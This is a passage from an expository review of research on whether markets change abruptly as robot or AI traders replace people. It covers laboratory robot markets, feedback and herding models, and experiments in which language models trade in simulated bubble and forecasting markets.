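In the Bristol and Madrid markets, the robots belonged to the experimenter and each person competed against them. In real markets, people usually decide when to switch a program on and can often switch it off. In *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024), participants could use robots and still trade by hand. Some could halt and replace their robots at will, while others could not stop a robot or had to use one. The experiment therefore bears on human supervision, which the Bristol markets did not test.

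The market followed a 1988 design by Smith, Suchanek and Williams, in which traders can work out what an asset is worth from the payments it will make, yet reliably bid its price far above that value. Asparouhova and colleagues expected robots to reduce this mispricing, especially when participants were more firmly committed to using them. But the mispricing was as large and frequent as when everybody traded by hand.

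*Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, a University of Melbourne summary of the experiment, reports that early periods in markets with robots had a wider gap between buying and selling prices, along with flash crashes and sudden surges that did not occur under manual trading. Participants who combined robots with manual trading did slightly better than the others.

This is the clearest laboratory evidence that robots can cause sudden price movements in a market that otherwise lacks them. But the disruption was concentrated in the early periods, so it may have come from people learning to use unfamiliar tools. If the market had entered a different phase, the crashes should have continued as long as participants kept using robots to the same extent.

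The experiment is also poorly suited to finding a critical share of machines. Many participants chose when to use robots, so the robots' share of trading partly depended on what happened in the market. For example, if a crash made people switch their robots off, a low share of machines would follow the crash instead of preventing it. *For Better or For Worse* (Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues, 2022) has the same limitation because its participants also choose between manual trading and robots.

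### Adding people to a market of robots

Feldman and Friedman (2008), in *Humans, Robots and Market Crashes*, worked in the opposite direction, adding people to a simulated market that already had bubbles and crashes. Of these experimenters, only they varied the share of human traders. They compared all-robot markets with markets that had one person and 29 robots, five people and 25 robots, or five people and five robots. They defined a crash as a fall of at least half from the highest price of the previous 26 simulated weeks.

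In the markets with 30 traders, Feldman and Friedman found no statistically significant difference in how crashes were distributed with and without people (p = 0.50 for one person and 0.15 for five). In the markets with ten traders, five inexperienced people clearly made crashes more frequent.

The way the simulation sets prices helps to explain this result. Each trader chooses an exposure u, which is the part of his wealth that he holds in the risky asset. If V is the asset's fundamental value and ū is the average exposure, weighted by wealth, the price is:

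P = V · ū²

Suppose all traders are equally wealthy and start with u = 1, and five people then cut their exposure to one half. In a market of ten, ū falls to 0.75 and the price falls by 44 percent. In a market of 30, ū falls only to about 0.92 and the price falls by 16 percent. People in the laboratory also acted more alike in the smaller market, particularly in periods with crashes.

Markets with a larger share of humans had more crashes, which runs counter to the claim about humans leaving the loop. This result does not show that removing people makes markets safer, because the robots followed one particular model and crashed even without humans. The human share also rose from 17 to 50 percent as the market shrank from 30 traders to ten, and Feldman and Friedman had no market with 15 people and 15 robots to separate the two effects.

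The difference in results between the two market sizes is not evidence of a threshold either, because it is also compatible with a human influence that grows smoothly with the human share. The largest gap between the two distributions of crashes, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25 with five people among 30 traders and 0.50 with five among ten. The smaller gap could be due to chance, or it could be a weaker version of the same effect.

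### How far a market of twelve can test the claim

The Bristol result is weak evidence against a phase transition, because with only twelve traders even a real one would look gradual. The rules also limited how badly the markets could fail, since each trader could only buy or only sell, and nobody could trade at a loss. Cartlidge and Cliff acknowledge that such markets can't produce the sub-second price jumps that Johnson and colleagues found, which is why they measured who traded with whom instead. Efficiency is also an insensitive measure. In 1993 the economists Gode and Sunder showed that programs posting random prices could capture about as much of the available profit as people, provided the programs never traded at a loss. If the rules of the auction produce most of the efficiency, it may stay high even when traders' behaviour changes a great deal.

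Another problem is that short sessions mostly capture people who are still learning. In Feldman and Friedman's markets with five people and five robots, crashes became less frequent over time when trading costs were standard. A roughly hour-long session also misses slower changes, such as experienced traders leaving a market where robots keep beating them.

All the robots in these experiments followed rules their designers had written. The Bristol robots learned from recent prices, but their assigned limits set what each unit was worth to them, so they had little reason to follow a crowd. An AI agent that runs on a language model has to form its own view of what an asset is worth, and may rely more on what others are doing. De Marzo and colleagues found that capable models tend to follow a majority, which gives some reason to expect this. We therefore can't infer from these results how strongly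 AI agents would herd, even if they show how speed alone affects a market.

People may also trade differently when they know that machines are present, as Cartlidge and Cliff note, citing experiments by Grossklags and Schmidt. An experimenter who replaces people with robots therefore has to control what the remaining people believe about their opponents. Otherwise, a change in behaviour caused by those beliefs could be mistaken for an effect of the robots themselves.

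A direct test would keep the number of traders fixed while replacing people with robots a few at a time, then reverse the process to check for hysteresis. Traders would need to be able to both buy and sell, so that prices could crash. Cartlidge and Cliff suggest varying the proportion of robots in future work, but warn that progress will be slow because every run needs paid volunteers in a room. They have since worked on a web-based exchange that would let many more people take part remotely.

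## Models in which a larger share of machines causes a sudden change

Unlike a laboratory market, a mathematical model can include infinitely many traders and any share of machines. This avoids a problem with small markets, where a sudden change can look gradual. But the model's designer also chooses how people and machines respond to one another, and a sudden change may result only from that choice.

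### How feedback multiplies a shock

Suppose bad news lowers a price by 1 percent, and traders react by selling enough to lower it by another r percent. They react to this further fall in the same proportion, which takes off another r² percent, and so on. The total fall, in percent, is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

Feedback doubles the original shock if r is 0.5 and makes it ten times as large if r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, each round is at least as large as the last and the sum has no limit. A real price would then keep falling until something outside the formula stopped it, such as a trading halt or bargain hunters stepping in to buy.

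The machines' share, their similarity and the market's depth all affect r. As an illustration, suppose that only machines react to price changes. If they made up the whole market and all sold together, they would sell 12,000 shares for each 1 percent fall. Let φ be their actual share of the market, s the fraction of their orders that remains after their buying and selling cancel out, and D the number of shares that moves the price by 1 percent. Then:

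r = 12,000 × φ × s / D

| Machines' share φ | Similarity s | Depth D | r | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 10,000 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10,000 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 10,000 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 10,000 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 1.08 | no limit |

With a similarity of 0.8 and a depth of 10,000 shares, raising the machines' share from 80 to 100 percent increases the multiplier from about 4 to 25. This is a crossover because r never reaches 1, though it would look like a break on a chart. If the machines all act alike, r reaches 1 when they make up 83 percent of the market. A smooth rise in their share can therefore cause a break only if they are similar enough and the market is shallow enough. If machines buy when prices fall, r is negative and they dampen shocks. With r at −0.5, they would remove a third of the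 original fall.

The simplest herding model, m = tanh(Jm + F), contains the same multiplier. When J is below 1 and the news F is weak, the model reduces to m = F / (1 − J), so J corresponds to r. Above J = 1, the response stays finite only because tanh flattens once nearly everyone is on the same side.

### Opinions in a mixed population

Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey (2022), in *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition*, vary the machines' share directly. Each agent in their model, human or machine, holds one of two opinions, +1 or −1, for example on whether a patient should have an operation. Agents influence one another in pairs and also in threes. If all the agents are of one kind, their average opinion m settles where:

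m = tanh(Km² + Jm + h)

Here J is the strength of pairwise influence, K is the strength of three-way influence and h is a bias that all agents share.

The source of a jump can be seen by setting J and h to zero, which makes the response to an imbalance m equal to tanh(Km²). If K is 2 and m is 0.1, the response is about 0.02, so the imbalance dies away. Squaring makes any small imbalance tiny, so an evenly split population can't drift towards one side. But a large imbalance can sustain itself. With the same K and m = 0.9, the response is about 0.92, so the majority grows. Once K exceeds about 1.72, the population can rest either at an even split or with a large majority for +1.

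Contucci and colleagues select the more probable of these two states by comparing the value of:

Km³/3 + S(m)

S(m) measures how many combinations of individual opinions produce the average m. It is the logarithm of their number, divided by the number of agents:

S(m) = −((1+m)/2) · ln((1+m)/2) − ((1−m)/2) · ln((1−m)/2)

An even split can arise from the most combinations of opinions, so it has the highest S, ln 2 = 0.693, but influence adds nothing to its total. When the average opinion m is 0.948, S is only 0.120, but influence adds 0.573 if K is about 2.016, which makes the two totals equal. Above that value of K, the one-sided state is more probable and the average opinion jumps from 0 to about 0.95, so 97 percent of agents hold the same opinion.

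This jump depends on the population having time to reach its most probable state. At K = 2.016, a majority grows by itself only if about 78 percent already hold the opinion +1. A large population that starts evenly split could therefore stay that way well past the critical value. Contucci and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out time, and that a group facing an urgent medical decision may never reach equilibrium.

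Three-way influence is also an odd form of conformity, because it depends on m² and so pushes agents towards +1 even when the majority holds −1. Two agents who both oppose an operation make a third more likely to favour it, and traders have no obvious reason to behave this way.

Jumps can occur without this term, but it makes them easier to produce. *Phase diagram and fluctuations in the cubic mean field Ising model* (Can and Dang, 2026) describes the model's behavior for every combination of K, J and h with K above zero. A jump is possible only if J exceeds a threshold that falls as K rises. By the paper's formula, the threshold is close to 1, as in the simplest herding model, when three-way influence is very weak, and it reaches zero when K is about 1.30. Below the threshold, the average opinion changes smoothly no matter how the bias changes.

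In the version with both people and machines, α is the machines' share. The strength of influence within a group of three can differ depending on whether the group has zero, one, two or three machines. If all four strengths equal K, and there are no biases or pairwise influences, every agent responds to K times the square of the overall average opinion, so α drops out of the equation. Contucci and colleagues accordingly find that composition has no effect, and the jump comes at the same K whatever the machines' share.

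Composition matters when the strengths differ. Suppose that only groups of three machines exert any influence. For a given machine, the chance that two other agents picked at random are both machines is α², so it responds to α²K times the square of the machines' average opinion. The machines therefore jump when α²K reaches 2.016, which gives a critical share of:

α = √(2.016 / K)

The critical share of machines is 50 percent if K is 8 and 71 percent if K is 4. Below that share, adding machines changes nothing. If K is less than 2.016, no jump occurs even when every agent is a machine.

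In the cases that Contucci and colleagues plot, stronger influence among machines, or between machines and people, lowers the share of machines needed for a jump, while stronger influence among people raises it. In some cases they also give each group its own bias. The population then leans towards −1 when people dominate and towards +1 when machines do, and some settings produce two separate jumps with an undecided state in between.

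This is the kind of result that would support the claim, because the control parameter is the machines' share and the change is discontinuous. But the model describes opinions rather than a market, so it leaves out rising prices, which deter buyers and would work against the jump. The equations are also not specific to AI. Contucci and colleagues say the equations apply to many mixed populations, and researchers have used the same class of models to study immigration and energy use. No data yet show whether machines influence people in the ways that would produce a jump.

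### When the use of AI itself jumps

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, apply the feedback multiplier to a market. In the model, investment institutions estimate an asset's value, some with AI and others with human judgement. The human errors are independent, so they largely cancel out across many institutions. The AI systems share part of their error because they have similar designs and learn from similar data. The parameter ρ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures this similarity.

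Prices can also change what an asset is worth. When a company's share price falls, for example, it may have to pay more to borrow, which reduces its real value. In the model, a fraction β of any gap between price and value passes into the value in the next period, so a mistake that the AI systems share can partly come true. These parts combine as:

r = φρβ / λ′

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, and λ′ is the effective price impact. Feedback multiplies extreme losses by 1 / (1 − r). Meng and Chen point out that any model with feedback produces a multiplier of this form.

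As long as r stays below 1, the multiplier changes smoothly with φ. The discontinuity in their model comes from the institutions' decisions to adopt AI. Each institution switches if the benefit exceeds its switching cost, and the benefit grows as others switch, partly because of career pressure. A fund manager who loses money usually keeps her job if she did what everybody else was doing, but may lose it if she did something different.

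For some levels of career pressure, AI use has three balance points: a stable low one, a stable high one, and an unstable tipping point between them. As career pressure increases, the low balance point and the tipping point move toward each other until they meet and disappear, and AI use jumps to the high balance point.

The herding equation with J = 1.2 can illustrate this if m measures AI use, from −1 when no institution uses AI to 1 when all do, and F stands for career pressure. When F is zero, AI use can hold steady at 17 percent. As F increases, AI use rises gradually to 30 percent and then jumps to 87 percent.

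In this model, career pressure is the control parameter and the machines' share is the order parameter. The risk multiplier jumps only because the share does. Meng and Chen therefore offer a reason why people might leave the loop suddenly. This differs from the claim that a market breaks when the machines' share passes a critical value. If regulators held AI use at successive levels from 30 to 87 percent, risk would rise smoothly, provided r stayed below 1.

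In Meng and Chen's own simulation of 500 institutions, AI use grows from 10 percent along an S-shaped curve and levels off at 40.5 percent. They consider this consistent with their theory, although adoption neither jumps nor becomes nearly complete. They attribute the incomplete adoption to the limited number of institutions and the differences between them.

### Whether AI use makes the market shallower

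Meng and Chen also argue that risk grows faster and faster as AI spreads, because AI erodes market depth. They derive a price impact of the form:

λ = λ₀ / √(1 + cφ²)

The constant c is larger when the AI systems are more similar or their common error is greater. The reasoning is that a market maker can partly predict orders that resemble one another, so he loses less to better-informed traders and needs to move the price less after each order.

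The paper lists λ as price impact, so a fall in λ means that the market has become deeper. But its argument treats λ as depth and a fall in λ as a loss of depth. This affects the result because the formula divides by λ′, so lower price impact makes feedback stronger, whereas in the basic mechanism feedback is weaker when each sale moves the price less.

If r were instead proportional to φλ, it would grow in proportion to φ / √(1 + cφ²). Each additional AI user would then add less to r than the one before, so the acceleration would disappear. Dividing by λ might still make sense if traders placed much larger orders in a deeper market, but each share they sold would also move the price less, and the model would have to show which effect is larger.

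*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), which uses a similar multiplier, treats price impact in the usual way, describing a collapse in liquidity as a rise in λ towards infinity. Meng and Chen's own simulation also makes price impact rise with recent volatility. Career pressure alone can still produce the jump in AI use, but the problem leaves us unsure how dangerous that jump would be.

### What the estimates rest on

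Meng and Chen estimate that φ is about 0.70, ρ about 0.60 and β about 0.28, which gives a product of 0.118. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which implies a λ′ between 0.34 and 0.78 and a multiplier between 1.18 and 1.54. Feedback would therefore make extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger.

These figures are far from r = 1, where the multiplier has no limit. According to Meng and Chen's formula for λ, price impact can fall by at most 30 percent as the share of institutions using AI rises from 70 to 100 percent. Even with the largest fall, the highest estimate of r would rise from 0.35 to only 0.71, for a multiplier of 3.5. For r to reach 1, the systems would have to become more similar or the feedback from prices would have to strengthen. Meng and Chen expect both as AI spreads.

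The figure for φ is the hardest to accept. It comes from the convergence of portfolios in Form 13F filings, in which large investment managers report their US shareholdings each quarter. Between 2013–2016 and 2016–2022, the average similarity of two managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 to 0.100, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. The overlap between their ten largest holdings rose from 38 to 52 percent. This is good evidence that portfolios converged, but the filings don't show who used AI. Portfolios also become more alike when index funds grow or when a few widely held companies become more valuable.

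Meng and Chen try to isolate the effect of AI by using each manager's holdings before 2016. They treat a large stake in the 50 most widely held shares as a sign of openness to technology, and combine it with other managers' later convergence. The combination predicts a manager's own convergence, including among managers with no index-tracking holdings, while versions based on interest in blockchain or cloud computing do not predict it. But managers who already liked popular shares may have converged on them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the method predicts similar portfolios, not recorded use of AI. Meng and Chen call the evidence suggestive.

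Meng and Chen derive ρ from the returns of institutions that mention AI in their filings. Differences in returns between pairs of these institutions vary 36 percent less than those between other pairs. If the two groups otherwise make errors of similar size, the part of the error that AI systems share accounts for 36 percent of its variance. This share equals ρ², so ρ is 0.60. They estimate β from how long gaps between prices and estimated values persist, but concede that such gaps can also persist because investors take time to learn.

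One of their tests does favour shared errors over a rival explanation, that investors with borrowed money sell at different speeds during a crisis. If that were the cause, returns within each group should spread out under stress. The spread rose to 1.41 times its calm level among other institutions but only 1.08 times among AI users, an increase that chance could easily explain. However, the data cover few crises, and because they are quarterly, they cannot show how AI users behave during a crash that lasts minutes.

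The 2010 crash fits these numbers poorly. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* also sets φ at about 0.7 for 2010, but there φ means the share of the market that algorithms made up, not the share of institutions using AI. It calculates a multiplier of about 1.3 and calls this consistent with a market fall of 6 to 10 percent after a fundamental shock of 3 to 5 percent. But multiplying that shock by 1.3 gives a fall of only 3.9 to 6.5 percent.

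### Loss of human skill

Meng and Chen's model also covers what happens to people who rely on AI. In each period, the variance of human errors grows according to:

new variance = old variance × (1 + κd)

Here d is how much an institution relies on AI, from 0 to 1, and κ is the rate at which skill fades. If the institution relies on AI completely (d = 1) and κ = 0.02, as in the simulation, the variance doubles in 35 periods. As people lose skill, they become a worse alternative to AI, which encourages further reliance. The AI may also appear more accurate than it is, because its predictions partly come true through their effect on prices.

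As a result, reducing career pressure to its old level would not bring human judgement back. In the simulation, the move to high AI use takes about eight years, and the return takes more than fifteen. An institution could keep people formally in charge while they gradually lost the ability to overrule the machine.

Meng and Chen also present a theorem that hysteresis cannot arise in this class of models unless skill, or something similar, deteriorates over time. This is hard to reconcile with the balance points in their own adoption game. The herding equation with J = 1.2 produces hysteresis even though it includes no loss of skill. Its thresholds for jumping up and dropping back would coincide only if some rule always picked the same balance point when there were several. Skill loss would therefore widen a gap that already exists between the thresholds.

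It is uncertain whether investors lose skill in this way. Meng and Chen draw on research about pilots whose manual flying skills declined under automation. They also find that the longer investment advisers have used AI, the more their official filings emphasise it relative to human judgement, but the wording of filings doesn't measure skill. They acknowledge that advisers might delegate work to AI sensibly and keep the skills to take it back. Interruptions such as Italy's ban on ChatGPT could help settle the question by showing how quickly people's forecasts recover when AI is unavailable.

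### Machines that interpret the market alike

Similar systems might be dangerous even when their predictions differ. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, model each AI trader in two stages. The trader first converts market data, such as recent returns and order flow, into a set of features, then weights these features to forecast the next return. Two traders with the same features but different weights may disagree in calm times, but both will miss any danger that the features leave out.

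Qiu and Han define the representation distance between two traders as the typical gap between their features across many market conditions. It helps to limit how far their forecasts can differ:

forecast distance ≤ C₁ × difference in weights + C₂ × representation distance

C₁ and C₂ are constants. As the representation distance shrinks, only the different weights can keep the forecasts apart.

They propose a critical distance below which the traders increasingly buy and sell together and the risk of extreme losses rises sharply. Above it, the traders disagree enough that many of their orders cancel out. The critical distance would be greater than zero, so the danger would begin before the systems became identical.

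The sudden change occurs only if three assumptions hold together. The market maker must provide less liquidity as unsold shares pile up, so that each sale moves the price more than the last. Traders must be slow to change their positions, which lets large holdings build up unnoticed. And all traders must use the same estimate of volatility, based on recent returns. In the model, a trader's target position is proportional to its forecast divided by estimated variance, so if a calm period halves the variance estimate, the target doubles. A shock then raises the estimate for all traders at once, and they all try to reduce their positions.

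The common volatility estimate would make traders cut their positions at the same time even if they interpreted the market differently. But if half of them had bet on a rise and half on a fall, their trades would largely cancel out. Similar features matter because they put most traders on the same side before the cuts begin.

The critical distance is still a hypothesis. Qiu and Han describe simulations that could test it but do not report results. One valuable design compares groups that have about equally diverse forecasts but differ in how diverse their features are, first in calm conditions and then under stress. If the group with similar features did worse only under stress, ordinary checks on whether forecasts agree would miss the danger.

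Their plan for locating the threshold is weaker. They would vary the distance in 15 steps, fit two straight lines to the results, and take the point where the lines meet as the critical distance. Two lines fitted to a smooth curve also meet somewhere, so they could find a threshold where none exists. They intend to check whether different measures of risk give similar thresholds, which would help, but smooth curves can bend in similar places too. A stronger test would be to repeat the simulations with more traders and see whether the bend became sharper.

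Every trader in this model except the market maker is an AI system, so the model can't show what happens as people leave. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (Rosenzweig, 2026) has the same limitation. It reports abrupt changes in an all-machine market as the number of liquidity providers, or the depth they can see, varies.

### Whether the machines' share is ever enough

A growing share of machines can greatly change who trades without causing a sudden jump. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) models a market with two types of trader. Disciplined traders follow careful rules, while the others rely on emotion or rules of thumb, and whichever type performs better grows. AI and algorithms make disciplined trading cheaper. In Zhang's numerical example, disciplined traders settle at 37.5 percent of the market when they have a cost disadvantage of 0.4. As that disadvantage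 falls to zero, the formula gives a share that rises smoothly to 62.5 percent. Disciplined traders profit from other people's mistakes, so their advantage shrinks as they become more common.

If each type mainly harms the other, the same model has a tipping point. With the signs reversed in Zhang's example, a 37.5 percent share of disciplined traders becomes a threshold above which they take over and below which they disappear. The outcome then depends on their starting share, even if no trader becomes less skilled. Zhang suggests that crowding among traders with similar data and models could cause this reversal, as may have happened to quantitative funds in August 2007. This is a conjecture, because the model has no prices and does not treat AI traders as a separate type.

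A jump therefore requires a response that reinforces itself strongly enough to overcome whatever holds it back, such as prices that deter buyers or traders who disagree. A rise in the machines' share can trigger a jump when it is the last condition to change, but only if machines differ from the people they replace and already influence one another strongly enough for a jump to occur at some share below 100 percent. Similarly, in the crowding model of sub-second price jumps, the jumps depend on the number of different strategies per trader, regardless of who uses them.

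The critical point may also move with economic conditions. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas, 2026) models investment funds that lend to emerging economies. Funds with independent errors steady the flow of money, while funds with similar errors can amplify shocks. Amplification begins at a lower level of similarity when a country's economy weakens, so funds that are stabilising in good times can become destabilising in a crisis.

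Toledo and colleagues test this on flows of money into and out of shares in 19 emerging markets between 2000 and 2024. After changes in US monetary policy, algorithmic herding increased outflows only when markets were already volatile, and faster trading alone had no comparable effect. The result weakens when the 2008–09 crisis is excluded, and its statistical significance depends on how they define stress. They also measured average flows, whereas Meng and Chen's theory concerns extreme losses. If the threshold falls under stress, a safe level of similarity estimated from calm years would be too high for a crisis.

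## Simulated markets of AI traders compared with human markets

If AI agents trading among themselves produced much the same prices as people do, there would be little reason to expect a phase transition as AI agents replaced humans. To compare the two kinds of market, researchers have put language models through experiments that economists first ran with human volunteers. Most of these experiments test whether traders will push a price far above what the asset is worth.

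### The bubble experiment

The usual experiment is a variant of the 1988 design that Asparouhova and colleagues used for their robots. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5 percent interest per period. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, so 0.7 on average. When the market ends, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. In each period, all traders submit their orders at once, and a computer sets a single price for the trades.

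A share pays an expected dividend of 0.7 per period, the same as the interest on 14 units of cash, so it is worth 14 throughout. Someone who pays 20 gives up 1 unit of interest each period for that dividend, and loses another 6 if she still holds the share at the end. She can expect to profit only by selling it to someone else for more.

People reliably pay more for the asset than it is worth. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran 19 human markets of 30 periods with students and staff of the California Institute of Technology and with online volunteers. The average price was typically about 21 units away from the asset's fundamental value of 14.

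They then ran the same market with 20 copies of one language model, apparently three times for each of six models. Prices typically stayed within one unit of 14 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash. GPT-3.5 produced a bubble that never burst, and its prices were the furthest from 14, though typically by only about five units. Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the share well below 14 before correcting. In three further markets, each with four copies of all six models, prices stayed near 14 twice and formed a modest bubble once. Henning and colleagues conclude that language models trade more rationally than people, and that researchers should not use them to imitate human markets.

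### Why two similar studies disagree

*Dissecting AI Trading* describes a similar experiment but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It tests 14 models in 20-period markets, each with either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies each of two. It analyses 3,211 price changes between periods, which would correspond to 169 markets. On average, the price rose above 14 early on, peaked and fell back, as it does when people trade. During bubbles, the agents gave more weight in their written plans to buying overpriced shares to resell.

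The table shows how far prices typically strayed from 14, calculated as the square root of each study's mean squared error.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | *Dissecting AI Trading* |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | not tested | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | not tested | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 0.2 |
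| DeepSeek V3 | not tested | 0.03 |

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. *Dissecting AI Trading* counts any price above 14 as a bubble and looks for patterns known from human markets, whereas Henning and colleagues compare the size of pricing errors. By that second measure, even the worst model in the later study made errors only about half as large as those people made in the earlier one. This comparison is rough because the later markets were shorter, which gave traders less time to accumulate the cash that lets them bid prices higher.

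However, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took part in both studies, and their errors were about six times as large in the second, even though the instructions there stated that the share was always worth exactly 14. The two studies used different instructions and a different number of periods, and neither tested which of these differences matters. Until someone does, neither set of figures is a safe estimate of how these models would trade on a real exchange.

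Meta's Llama 3.1 produced some of the worst bubbles in the study, while its successor priced the share almost perfectly. If many firms used the same model and upgraded it in the same week, their market could change abruptly even if no humans left it.

A model that prices an asset well in this experiment won't necessarily do well in other markets. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in a double auction, the type of market Cartlidge and Cliff used in Bristol. Prices did not always converge to equilibrium, and they converged less well than in human markets. One likely reason is that traders in the bubble experiment can calculate the share's value with a single division, while traders in a double auction have to discover a price that none of them can calculate alone.

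### Trend-following and the effect of instructions

*Dissecting AI Trading* traces its bubbles to two habits that human investors share. One is selling winners too early. Agents were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above what they had paid. The effect is small and may not be a bias. The study treats the four shares each agent starts with as if they had cost 14, so for an agent that has bought no others, a "gain" means the price is above the true value, which is a good reason to sell. The effect remains after controlling for the agents' own price forecasts, but in one version it falls from 5 points to 1.6.

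The evidence for trend-following is stronger. After a 10 percent price rise in the latest period, an agent's forecast of the total return over the next ten periods was 4 to 6 percentage points higher. Since the agents also act on their forecasts more consistently than people do, a rising price attracts buyers who push it up further.

The study then gave every agent in a market an extra instruction that encouraged or discouraged one of 20 habits of thought. The results have no stated unit but appear to be average prices. The figure was 17.0 without extra instructions. It rose to between 22.0 and 22.5 with instructions to chase momentum, ride the bubble or believe in a new era, and fell to 14.7 with an instruction to stop extrapolating from past prices.

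Encouraging agents to follow the herd had almost no effect, with a figure of 17.1. This may be because the agents saw past prices and trading volumes but not what any other trader was doing, so they could follow the herd only by following the price.

These results show that whoever writes the instructions for a market of AI agents can set how strongly price changes feed back into further price changes, which nobody can do with a crowd of people. However, the study compared only three settings for each habit, too few to show whether prices respond gradually or change abruptly at some point.

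### Forecasting markets and their built-in tipping point

Another group of experiments removes trading altogether. Six participants forecast the price of an asset, a computer sets the price from their average forecast, and participants earn more when their forecasts are accurate. With interest of 5 percent and a dividend of 3, the asset is worth 60, and the rule is:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

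Suppose the last price was 100, which is 40 too high. If everybody forecasts 100 again, the new price is 98.1 and the gap shrinks. If everybody forecasts 110, the new price is 107.6 and the gap grows. The tipping point is a forecast of 102, which keeps the price at 100. That forecast implies a gap of 42, 5 percent wider than the last one. A bubble therefore grows if participants on average expect the gap to widen by more than 5 percent, and dies away if they expect less.

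del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, were among the first to try this with language models. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2024, with six agents and 50 periods per market. Both models followed trends, as people do. On a scale where 1 means expecting the latest price change to repeat in full, people averaged 0.67. GPT-4 was close to that and GPT-3.5 was higher. GPT-3.5 produced large swings that resembled bubbles, while GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60.

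They also tested a market in which higher forecasts lower the price, as happens when farmers who expect a good price plant more. Neither people nor models showed a clear tendency to follow trends in this market. People reached the equilibrium price within about ten periods, GPT-4 within 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 after about 25. A model's tendency to follow trends therefore depends on the market, and a value measured in one market may not hold in another. GPT-4 failed to settle in either market when it could recall only one of its previous answers.

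The models' strategies varied less than people's did. This matters for stability, because feedback grows when fewer orders cancel out.

### Differences between models

Saxena and colleagues ran the rising-price version with 15 newer models, using six copies of one model at a time, and compared the results with those of six human groups from a 2008 experiment. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the true value, for at least three periods. Forecasts could not exceed 1,000.

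| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | – | – |

One other model, OLMO-Think, always produced bubbles, and eight others never did. Qwen3-14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, came closest to people in how often and how far it overpriced the asset. But its bubbles formed more than twice as fast as human ones and took longer to deflate.

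Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when models are moderately capable, because weak models don't extrapolate aggressively enough to start one and the strongest models correctly value the asset at 60. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when they switched off its step-by-step reasoning, which supports this explanation. If they are right, markets would become less stable and then more stable as models become more capable. But o3, one of the more capable models in the study, produced a bubble every time, so ability can't be the whole explanation.

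Several of the stronger models also recognised the experiment from their training data. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, although the instructions did not include it. Its stable forecasts may therefore be partly due to prior knowledge that it would lack in a real market.

Saxena and colleagues argue that the bubbles they found challenge the view that language models calm markets. But part of the contrast between the two experiments could arise because forecasters can name any price up to 1,000 without spending money, while traders in the bubble experiment can spend only the cash they have.

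### Calm models in restless company

Nearly all the models behaved consistently when they traded only with copies of themselves, but results varied when Saxena and colleagues put six different models into one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, formed bubbles when trading with their own copies, yet 52 percent of the mixed-market runs had a bubble. The price barely moved in 30 percent of the runs, and in the other 18 percent it was unsteady but didn't reach the size of a bubble. Some markets were fairly calm for 25 periods before the price rose sharply.

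A market close to a tipping point would behave like this, but so would any group of six in which one odd forecast shifts the average a lot. Running the market with 60 agents in the same proportions would help distinguish the two explanations. If the cause was chance forecasts by individual agents, these would largely cancel out in the larger group and the outcomes should become more alike.

The bubbles often pushed the price well above 650, which could not have happened if GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had kept forecasting 60. To study why they changed their forecasts, Saxena and colleagues put one of these models at a time into a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, earned less than they could have, and then started following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash also tried to predict what the others would forecast. Over 15 runs, it earned 536 of a possible 1,300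 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini.

*Dissecting AI Trading* also tested markets split equally between two models. In several pairings, the errors fell between those of the two models on their own, but in some they were about as bad as those of the more bubble-prone model.

Some models respond differently depending on which other traders are in the market, so it is risky to predict a critical share of machines by measuring people and machines separately and averaging their responses. If each trader who starts following the trend makes trend-following more profitable for the next, a small change in the mix of people and machines could have a large effect. This could plausibly cause an abrupt transition, but the experiments tried too few mixtures to show one.

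### Herding among traders with private information

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models copy other traders. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino in which 32 finance professionals in London traded in groups of eight. They replaced the professionals with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played four sessions of eight rounds.

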